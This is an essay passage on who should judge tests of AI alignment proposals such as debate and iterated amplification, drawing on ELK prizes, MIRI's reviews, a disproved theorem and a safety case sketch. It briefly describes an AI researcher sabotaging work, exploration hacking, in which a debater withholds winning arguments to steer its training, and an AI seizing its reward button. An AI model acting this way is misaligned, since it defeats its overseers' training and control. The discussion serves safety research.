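Authors know what each part of a proposal is for. In the 2018 debates about handwritten digits, the liar had to name a digit in advance. A tester repeating the debates might think this rule was a formality and drop it to save time. Irving or his co-authors could explain the mistake in a sentence.

Authors have often also seen other versions of their proposals fail. Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues had given up on free-form debates about physics more than a year before the New York group ran its first experiment. A tester who talks to such people can avoid spending months repeating their work. Authors also don't always protect their proposals. Christiano helped discover the problem of obfuscated arguments and published it with Barnes.

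Outsiders may also reach conclusions too quickly. Collins and Evans write in *Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002) that scientists who only hear about a dispute tend to become certain sooner than those working on it, because colleagues and journals pass on a simplified version. Someone who saw only the title of the New York group's first paper might decide that debate doesn't work, while Bowman, who helped run the experiment, changed his mind very slightly. But the people directly involved can also keep a question open too long, as Weber did with his gravitational waves.

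### The case against

Originators may have spent years on a proposal, and their reputation and funding may depend on it. Even honest originators could misuse a veto over tests, because almost every experiment departs from the written proposal somewhere, and they would naturally look hardest for departures in experiments where the proposal failed.

Originators can also revise a claim without noticing. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, traced the history of one of their own concepts by searching their old computer files. They had said in many talks that it came entirely from Collins's fieldwork in the late 1990s, but the files showed that it went back to earlier arguments about artificial intelligence. They had nothing to gain from this mistake, whereas an author explaining away a failed test has a reason to remember an intention that fits the result.

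A veto would also make criticism slower and harder. If a test counted only when an originator approved it, nobody could have said whether the New York group's second experiment counted, because Christiano didn't comment when Bowman reported it. A newcomer unknown to the originators would probably wait even longer than Bowman for an answer.

### People who can judge work they don't do

The concept of interactional expertise helps identify who besides the originators could judge a test. In 2002 Collins and Evans contrasted it with contributory expertise, which is enough skill to contribute to a field. Someone with interactional expertise can't do the work but can discuss it expertly with those who do. Collins and Evans argue that such a person can make technical judgements as well as a practitioner can, and that peer review would be impossible without this ability.

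Their main example is Collins himself, who spent years among gravitational-wave physicists. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect the waves with instruments 4 kilometres long. Barish said that noise in a 40-metre prototype was already about as low as LIGO needed, so the new instruments mainly had to be longer. Drawing on a LIGO scientist's objections, Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a set-up the large instruments would need. It had not, and Barish agreed that adding it might bring new kinds of noise, but he considered them a technical chore rather than a fundamental problem.

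Collins had noticed that a test left out a condition that would apply in the real case, which is what people want originators of alignment proposals to notice. Yet he had not invented the detector and could not have built one. He later passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a test where judges compared answers to technical questions, although the organisers had banned questions about mathematics. But when he tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up in another heated argument with the physicists, and he now calls the attempt futile.

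Reading papers is not enough to acquire this kind of expertise. According to *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), notes on one of their books, people who know a field only from its literature may not know what is important to those working in it. They need long conversations with practitioners, but these don't have to include the person who had the original idea. Someone who wants to learn how to run a debate about a hidden story should probably ask Michael and colleagues, who have done it, before asking Irving.

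The comparison with physics fails on the most important question, which is whether debate would work for supervising an AI far more capable than its overseers. Collins and Evans think one person can learn a field by talking only because other people in it are doing the work, and that the talk would become distorted without them. Nobody has yet supervised such an AI, so debate's originators can also only discuss the task, and their fluency isn't evidence that they are right.

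### Meaning, implications and results

An originator might claim authority over what they meant, what the proposal implies, or whether it works. These claims deserve very different amounts of deference.

The originator normally knows best what they meant, but a dated text is better evidence of it than their memory, and a tester can't be blamed for missing an intention that nobody wrote down. Collins and Evans similarly say of their own concept that authors' "only privilege" is special access to the origins of their ideas.

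An author starts out with a better understanding of what a proposal implies, but that doesn't entitle them to be believed over others. Anyone can work out the consequences of a written procedure, and authors sometimes get them wrong. For example, outsiders corrected a 2025 theorem on prover-estimator debate.

Authors do not get to decide whether their proposals work. Their private trials may be good evidence, but other people can judge those trials only after seeing what happened in them.

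Arguments about fairness usually mix up what the originator meant, what the proposal implies, and what will happen when it is tried. When Christiano told Bowman that longer debates would probably succeed, he was entitled to say that he had always meant debates with several turns, and the 2018 paper supports him. His view that the reading questions needed several turns was a claim about what the proposal implies, which Bowman could have checked against the theory. His expectation that longer debates would work was a prediction, and he could be wrong about it like anyone else.

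### Who decides what an essay is about

Yudkowsky's essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. Years later, a critic commented that the essay describes what people now call outer alignment, the problem of specifying what an AI should aim for, and that language models have made this look easier than the essay suggests. The critic expected Yudkowsky to deny meaning this, and wrote in advance that the comment responded to the text because what Yudkowsky had been thinking at the time was "unknowable to me". Yudkowsky did reject the reading, saying that the term was invented years after the essay and that he had only been showing that people can't express what they want as a set of precise physical conditions.

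Yudkowsky knows best what he intended in his 2007 essay. He was also right that someone could refute a larger argument about AI without refuting the essay's narrow point. The critic replied that he accepted the narrow point. He was criticizing an argument that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, had made around 2016 and 2017, partly by citing older essays. Another commenter agreed that the critique didn't depend on the essay being wrong.

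Yudkowsky's authority over the essay doesn't cover how an organisation later used it, which anybody can check by reading what MIRI published, or whether the problem has become easier. On the second question, he argued that developers can't connect a description of good outcomes directly to an AI, and that if they use a person pressing a button instead, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. The critic thought people could keep control, because checking work is usually easier than doing it and they could use other software to help. A reader can assess both arguments without knowing who wrote the essay.

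The critic also conceded that a parable has no explicit premises and so can't be wrong in a strong sense. That makes it a poor subject for a test. If only the author can say what a parable was meant to prove, he can always reply that the evidence is about something else.

### When an author's standards discourage critics

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that reading it could not make someone a core alignment researcher, because that took the ability to write the list unprompted, which is "what makes somebody a peer of its author". He added that some of his analysis was certainly mistaken, but that finding and fixing the flaws took the same ability. By this standard, a tester who learned about a problem by reading would not be qualified to correct the person who described it.

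One reader complained that most people would conclude they should keep quiet, even if they thought they had a solution, because they weren't Yudkowsky and couldn't think properly about the subject. The reader was in a discussion with a graduate student in mathematics, who had written a private list of disagreements and mentioned it only after Christiano published his own. The student thought no other field had a standard like Yudkowsky's, since nobody expects climate researchers to have discovered climate change themselves.

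Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" He said that people who disagreed with him should speak up, especially those who thought they had solutions. Another researcher advised readers to treat Yudkowsky's statements as claims to check and not to worry about earning his approval. Someone else found his bluntness useful because he was obviously not trying to look impressive, which made his feedback easier to trust.

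The student's own explanation partly supports each side. The main reason for not publishing was the effort of writing a proper reply, followed by a fear that, coming from an unknown newcomer, the list would look like the ramblings of someone with a shallow understanding. Zvi Mowshowitz, a well-known writer, explains in *On AGI Ruin* that he nearly didn't respond to the list "for fear of making stupid errors", and changed his mind after anonymous sponsors paid for his time. All these people eventually spoke, so their comments can't show how many others stayed silent. But they show that effort and fear of embarrassment already discourage critics when the author has asked for criticism and has no power to block it.

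### Authors as judges of their own contest

In early 2022 ARC, the non-profit that Christiano founded, offered prizes for solutions to its own problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows. ARC had published several training strategies, each with a counterexample, a situation in which the strategy would fail. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won if it survived all the published counterexamples, so that defeating it would require a new one.

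ARC judged whether an entry got past a public list of objections, which is much narrower than judging whether it worked. It gave prizes to strategies it could still defeat. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions and $274,000 in total.

This did not remove ARC's discretion. Someone had to decide whether a counterexample was new and realistic. Outsiders couldn't check those decisions without the winning entries, and a reader of *ELK First Round Contest Winners* asked where to find them. ARC could reply that it had promised to publish summaries of the proposals and their counterexamples after the deadline, and its final announcement did this for the main families of proposals. ARC also avoided an obvious conflict of interest. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* explains that Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

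The contest also gives some evidence that outsiders can understand a problem from a text. ARC reported that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar they would be. Such overlap would be unlikely if the entrants had badly misread the report. But the report was long and unusually explicit, and entrants could ask about the rules. Karnofsky estimated that he had spent 20 to 30 hours on it, and by the end he felt he understood the report well enough to nitpick.

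### Reviewers from outside

The opposite arrangement is to have people who had no part in the work judge it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried this with MIRI, which at the time mostly did mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner should work. MIRI chose five recent results, and Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, and eight outside academics to review them. Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why the research mattered.

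The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy compared the output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their reaction was hardly evidence about its progress. The founders of a worthless research programme could say the same, but MIRI said it beforehand and in some detail. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) includes the forecasts he made as MIRI's director. For a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, he gave a 20% chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 60% middling and 20% bad. For another, on learning from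 delayed feedback, he expected someone to object that it ignored standard simplifications, and one of the advisers did.

He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed feedback incorrect. One outside reviewer then found gaps in the proof of its main theorem and wrote that nobody could rely on the result as it stood, though the proof could probably be repaired. Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. The reviewer found the gaps without sharing MIRI's intuitions about which problems matter.

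Two of his other replies show when an author's greater experience is useful to readers. The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a common method that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Soares pointed to a coin-toss example in the paper where this method leads to near-certainty about the wrong things, and anyone can work through that example. When an adviser suggested avoiding a problem about self-improving systems by building them from separate modules, Soares answered that MIRI had tried this and quickly found that it didn't help. He may well have been right, but he gave no details, so readers had to take his word for it.

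In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms reasonable, but suggested that the importance of the results might be hard to assess from the papers alone. Soares wrote that neither of those two papers was very compelling by itself. He was interested in how they fitted together, which had led to a better result that MIRI had not yet published. He also said that choosing which problems to pursue depended on "inchoate mathematical intuitions" that had proved very hard to pass on.

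Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the research direction uncertain because it had trouble finding people clearly qualified to make one. It noted that Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have seen value that the others missed, or people who find such work promising may spend longer thinking about it. He had also collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). The increase over the first grant doesn't prove that the reviewers were wrong, since Open Philanthropy had kept that grant small partly to avoid seeming to endorse MIRI too strongly.

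The outside academics were most useful in judging what the papers proved and how new the results were. They were less able to say what the papers were for, and Soares's corrections on that point deserve to be believed. Neither he nor the reviewers could show whether the research would eventually make AI safer.

### Proposals without an owner

Deferring to the originator also requires someone willing to act as one. In the forum exchange about whether recursive reward modelling counts as amplification, Christiano wrote that he had introduced iterated amplification mostly as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise", and that he hadn't done the work needed to claim it as his own. He expected people to train AI systems roughly this way even if they never read his work, and pointed out that two similar methods had appeared at about the same time. In retrospect, he thought he had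 been naive to hope that people would separate the analysis from a claim to ownership, and he hoped he hadn't made it harder for others to get credit.

If Christiano doesn't claim to own the method, he has little basis for vetoing tests of it, and there is no sign that he wants to. As he understood it, the DeepMind group had arrived at recursive reward modelling mostly independently. Its members could therefore test their own method without asking him whether the test was fair.

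A disowned proposal can become so vague that no result counts against it, but Christiano listed what the scheme needs. Amplification must preserve alignment and produce a team smart enough to supervise the model it trains. Distillation must preserve alignment as long as the team is that smart. He expected at least one of these two steps to contain almost all of the difficulty. An outside tester can quote this list, say which requirement the experiment tests, and let readers decide whether the test is fair.

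Authors who have moved on from a proposal may judge it more candidly because they have less to lose, but they may also have forgotten the details or have no time to answer questions. If Christiano now said that a test of the 2018 scheme was unfair, a tester would need to know whether he was describing what he thought in 2018 or what he thinks now.

A proposal's originators may also disagree with each other. In the same comment, Christiano wrote that he and Irving both considered debate and iterated amplification nearly equivalent, in that probably both would work or neither would. If they were right, a clear failure of one would count against the other. Yet Christiano had turned to other methods by the end of 2021, while Irving was still publishing improved versions of debate in 2025. Debate's developers also disagree about whether the critic has to be honest. If an experiment produced better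 answers but the critic lied, it would be a partial failure by the 2018 paper's standard but might be a success by Brown-Cohen and Kenton's. Testers would therefore have to say in advance which standard they were using.

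## Ways to test a proposal without relying on its author's verdict

Before testing debate, a tester can write down whether it has to produce honest debaters or only better answers. This keeps the tester from later switching to whichever standard gives the better result. Psychologists do this through preregistration, putting a dated copy of their plan in a public registry.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

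Preregistration would have stopped Ought from choosing the pass marks for its film-review trial after seeing the results. But it restrains only the tester, so a proposal's author who never agreed to the plan can still say that it described the wrong experiment. People can also read the same plan differently. The Many Labs 4 team published its plan in advance, and critics still argued about how many participants the plan required.

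In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and commit beforehand to what each result would mean. Supporters of two theories of consciousness did this, registering opposing predictions and leaving the experiments to researchers committed to neither theory. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) playing a central part. Integrated information theory places consciousness mainly in densely connected regions at the back of the brain.

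The Cogitate Consortium (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Scanners or electrodes recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images shown for up to a second and a half. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory predicted that regions at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the image was visible. Those regions stayed active but did not stay synchronised.

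Both camps kept their theories, and each could point to other predictions that had come out right. The failed predictions weren't central to either theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a mathematical quantity that nobody can calculate for a whole brain, so the experiment couldn't test that claim directly. In Lakatos's terms, the theorists had mostly risked their protective belts. The agreement also didn't bind anyone else. In September 2023, after the first results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

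Still, no supporter of workspace theory can now say that it never predicted the second burst. Christiano never gave a number of turns for debate, so nobody can hold him to one. A signed agreement about debate would have to state the number of turns, how the judges are chosen, whether there is cross-examination, and what accuracy would count as a failure. It should also specify whether a failure would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Otherwise, a failure would count only against the originators' opinion about how long debates should be.

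The consciousness project took about seven years from planning to publication. Debate experiments switched from freelance writers to language models in about two years, so an agreement that took seven would probably cover debaters that experiments no longer used. Such an agreement also requires an originator who is still willing to defend the proposal.

### Writing out the whole argument

An originator can instead write down once, for everybody, what must be true for the proposal to work. Engineers do something similar in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) drafted one for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The paper's four authors include Irving, one of debate's originators, so testers can now quote him on what the method requires.

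In the sketch, a company uses a slightly superhuman AI as a researcher, and the concern is that the AI might sabotage the work, for example by inventing results. One copy of the AI answers developers' questions but can't run any code. Another works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The company has to defend four claims.

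| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to the point where neither could gain by changing strategy | Kenton and colleagues found no consistent improvement late in training, but the debaters may have missed better strategies |
| At that point, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases | The theory of prover-estimator debate supports this if people judge the final claims well and the arguments are stable. Nobody seems to have measured how often real arguments are stable |
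| The error rate stays low while the system is in use, because training continues | The main debate experiments did not test this |
| The setting can tolerate that many mistakes | This depends on what the system is able to do |

The last claim is the reason for resetting the data centre. A setting is low-stakes if the most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose a bad decision can waste at most £1,000 of computing time and the company retrains the AI after every 200 decisions. Even if every decision were bad, the company would lose at most £200,000 before it could correct the AI.

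An experimenter can use this list to specify which claim a test is about, so that a failure counts against that claim. For example, the first claim would be false if a debater avoided trying some winning arguments so that training would not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing one debater and training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that suggests it was not holding back. An outsider could run this check without asking Irving what debate is supposed to be.

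Writing the argument out also limits the damage when part of it is wrong. The sketch appeared in May 2025 and relied on a then-unpublished debate protocol. Outsiders later found a mistake in the protocol's main theorem, which weakened the support for the second claim but not the case for a low-stakes setting.

The sketch has few numbers, though. It uses ε for the tolerable error rate without giving it a value, and requires human judgements to be "sufficiently" reliable. A tester could therefore show that judges are wrong 10% of the time and still not know whether the second claim had failed. Buhl and colleagues don't think anybody could yet make a strong argument for safety from the sketch. An originator's list may also leave out something important that the originator is poorly placed to notice.

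### Problem lists for outsiders

UK AISI, the institute where Buhl's co-authors work, used the sketch to produce lists of open problems, hoping to attract specialists who don't work on alignment. It expected that people could understand most of the problems without the full safety case. For instance, a complexity theorist could improve a bound in a proof without an opinion on whether debate will make AI safe.

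UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list for its Alignment Project, has ten questions about debate protocols. One is whether stability, as the 2025 paper defined it, is the right notion. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun have partly answered this by finding and correcting a fault in the definition. Another is what protocols would work when the debaters have less computing power. The simpler protocol that the three published with Brown-Cohen in 2026 seems to help, since Bob only has to understand how the parts of an argument combine. But Brown-Cohen also co-wrote the 2025 protocol, so outsiders did only part of the 2026 work.

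The institute also listed seven experimental problems in May 2025. The first was to try debate, preferably the prover-estimator version, on people or current AI systems. Carro et al. and Elasky et al. have since run such experiments, but with other versions of debate. Two more of the problems were to find out how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice and whether small changes to the inputs change a debate's result. Nobody seems to have published answers to these two, which would help most in deciding whether past failures count against debate.

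Some problems still needed an author to explain them. The institute admitted that many were "not concrete enough to work on yet". One was to protect debates from systematic human error, and a forum reader asked what error wouldn't be systematic in a sufficiently detailed model. Someone on the institute's side replied with a more precise version, in which people answer some unknown 1% of questions wrongly. A good protocol should work out whether any choice of that 1% could reverse the debate's result and, if so, report that it is uncertain. A mathematician could start work on that version without asking what "systematic" meant.

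### Stating the proposal as a theorem

When a claim is stated as a theorem, anyone can refute it by finding a counterexample, whatever its author meant. This happened in October 2025 to John Wentworth, the critic who had called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He and David Lorell work on natural latents, a mathematical account of concepts that should stay the same across different descriptions of the world.

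Their theorem, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, concerns information that two sources share. Suppose two photographs show the same street, and either is enough to judge the weather. After seeing one photograph, you learn almost nothing more about the weather from the other. Let ε₁ and ε₂ measure how much you would still learn in each order. Now replace the actual weather with a guess drawn at random, using only the odds suggested by the second photograph. Someone who has seen the second photograph learns nothing about this guess from the first. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that the reverse is nearly true as well:

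remaining error ≤ 9 × the larger of ε₁ and ε₂

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a case in which the remaining error was more than 10 times the larger of the two. They soon found another in which the ratio grows without limit, so replacing 9 with a bigger number wouldn't make the theorem true.

They had also found the faulty step. The proof shrank all the errors until they were tiny and then used an approximation that holds only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. But the shrinking also reduced the probabilities themselves. If 1% and 4% shrink to 0.01% and 0.04%, the gap between them almost disappears, yet one is still four times the other.

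The authors first replied that the troublesome term might still vanish. After running the code and checking the algebra, they accepted the problem, and soon thought it more than 80% likely to be fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory". They had seen similar counterexamples but had blamed numerical error. One of the two challengers had also assumed this for a full day. Gillen and Harwood ruled out numerical error by using software that handles exact expressions instead of rounded decimals.

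The mistake also invalidated the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a result the authors had expected to underlie nearly all their later work on the subject. It stated that if a partly random summary captures what two sources share, a summary without any randomness does nearly as well. The refutation didn't show that this wider claim was false, and the challengers began trying to prove it. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood described examples in which the best non-random summary never seemed to have more than twice the error of the best random one.

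In August 2026 Lorell published a proof of the wider claim, written with AI help and checked by the program Lean. The proof guaranteed only that the error would be at most 1,771 times as large. Others have since lowered that number to 96. Because Lean checks each new proof, they didn't have to persuade Wentworth or Lorell that their reasoning was sound.

However, Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. A reader pointed out that an AI may prove something its user didn't intend. Someone else had already formalized the conjecture separately, and confirmed that the new proof covered that version too. This makes a mistake in formalizing the conjecture less likely.

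A proof doesn't show that the conjecture is a good account of shared concepts. Within two weeks of the refutation, Lorell had proved a version of the original theorem using a different measure of error, but wasn't sure whether to adopt that measure for the rest of the work. A proof can show what follows from each measure, but not which measure fits the idea. Even one of the people working to extend the 2026 proof didn't think it particularly important to the wider research programme.

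Debate has a similar gap between its theorems and its purpose. The main theorem of prover-estimator debate is about whether Alice's claims are correct, but UK AISI also wants to know whether she is honest, and an honest debater can be wrong. The existing theorems guarantee nothing on questions with no perfect answer, so the institute asks for a definition of honesty that could apply to such questions. Irving may have a better idea than most people of what the definition should capture, but once somebody writes one down, anyone can look for a dishonest debater who satisfies it.

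### Giving readers only the text

The most direct way to test whether a text is sufficient is to give it to people who can't ask the author anything. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, came close to this by asking AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without seeing the authors' code. The researchers developed the grading checklists, which had 8,316 items in total, with the papers' authors. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41% after 48 hours. AI agents have improved so much since then that their scores are out of date.

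The authors still helped decide what counted as a successful copy. The agents also received notes clarifying the papers, so the test didn't rely on the published text alone. Scores also depend on how the marks are weighted. An agent that writes all the right code but matches none of the results scores 75% if code counts for three quarters of the marks, and 25% if results do.

People who propose an alignment method could write a checklist for judging whether an experiment tests it fairly, before anyone runs one. For debate, the checklist might cover whether the dishonest debater had to commit to one answer, whether either side could cross-examine the other, and whether the debaters had been trained to win. Other people could then use it to grade every experiment, including the successful ones, without knowing the results.

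PaperBench tests whether readers can carry out a method, while *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether they can judge a proposal for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, so no human author could explain what they meant. Ten safety researchers scored 135 of them, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same two proposals agreed about which was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion didn't generally help, as agreement with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion was 49% afterwards. It rose to 68% only for judgements about which a researcher felt strongly confident. The final test consists of 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers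 agree with those labels 77% of the time. A more common measure gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

These rates say something about how far to trust a single expert. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two researchers each find it with probability a, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If researchers agreed 77% of the time, each would be right about 87% of the time, and if they agreed 53% of the time, each would be right about 62% of the time. An experienced reader's opinion of a randomly chosen proposal is therefore weak evidence, whether the reader supports or criticizes it.

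The reasons for the disagreements bear more directly on whether testers need an author. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort the recorded discussions:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would happen, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different views on what makes a proposal valuable | 21% |
| One researcher had misread the proposal | 17% |
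| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

An author could have cleared up the 23% of disagreements that came from misreadings or confusing passages. But 44% came from different expectations or values, and on those the author's opinion would count no more than anyone else's. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, so the share of misreadings may also be unusually high. A tester planning a real experiment would read far more carefully, although Nguyen spent four weeks on Christiano's scheme and still misread it.

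AI readers did worse. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Fable 5 reached 60% only at its highest reasoning setting and scored 48% at a low one. Models tended to prefer whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. AI models can't yet replace an independent panel in deciding whether an experiment fits a proposal. However, the test measures agreement with people's preferences, so it doesn't show whose choices would have led to better research.

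### What each arrangement needs from the originator

| Arrangement | What the originator has to do | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistration by the tester | Nothing | Whether the plan tests the proposal |
| Adversarial collaboration | Help design each test and sign predictions | Whether the predictions were central to the proposal |
| Safety case or problem list | Write down the requirements once and keep them up to date | Whether the list is complete, and how good is good enough |
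| Theorem | Choose definitions, or accept someone else's | Whether the definitions capture the idea |
| Checklist for grading experiments | Help write it before the results are known | How much each item should count |
| Readers with only the text | Nothing | Whether they understood it |

Methods that don't involve the originator are the least effective at preventing the originator's later objections. Adversarial collaboration is the most effective, but it takes the originator's time for every new experiment. A safety case or checklist takes time to prepare at the start, but any number of testers can then use it.

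Iterated amplification's originator, Christiano, is no longer actively developing it, so someone else would have to defend it in an adversarial collaboration. But an outsider could still turn his published requirements for amplification and distillation into a checklist and ask a few people who know the scheme well to correct it.

Debate can be tested in more ways, because Irving is still working on it and has helped to list its assumptions. He and a sceptic could choose a set of real questions and each predict how many have a stable argument for the right answer. They would also have to agree beforehand on the number below which debate wouldn't be worth using, which the safety case doesn't give.
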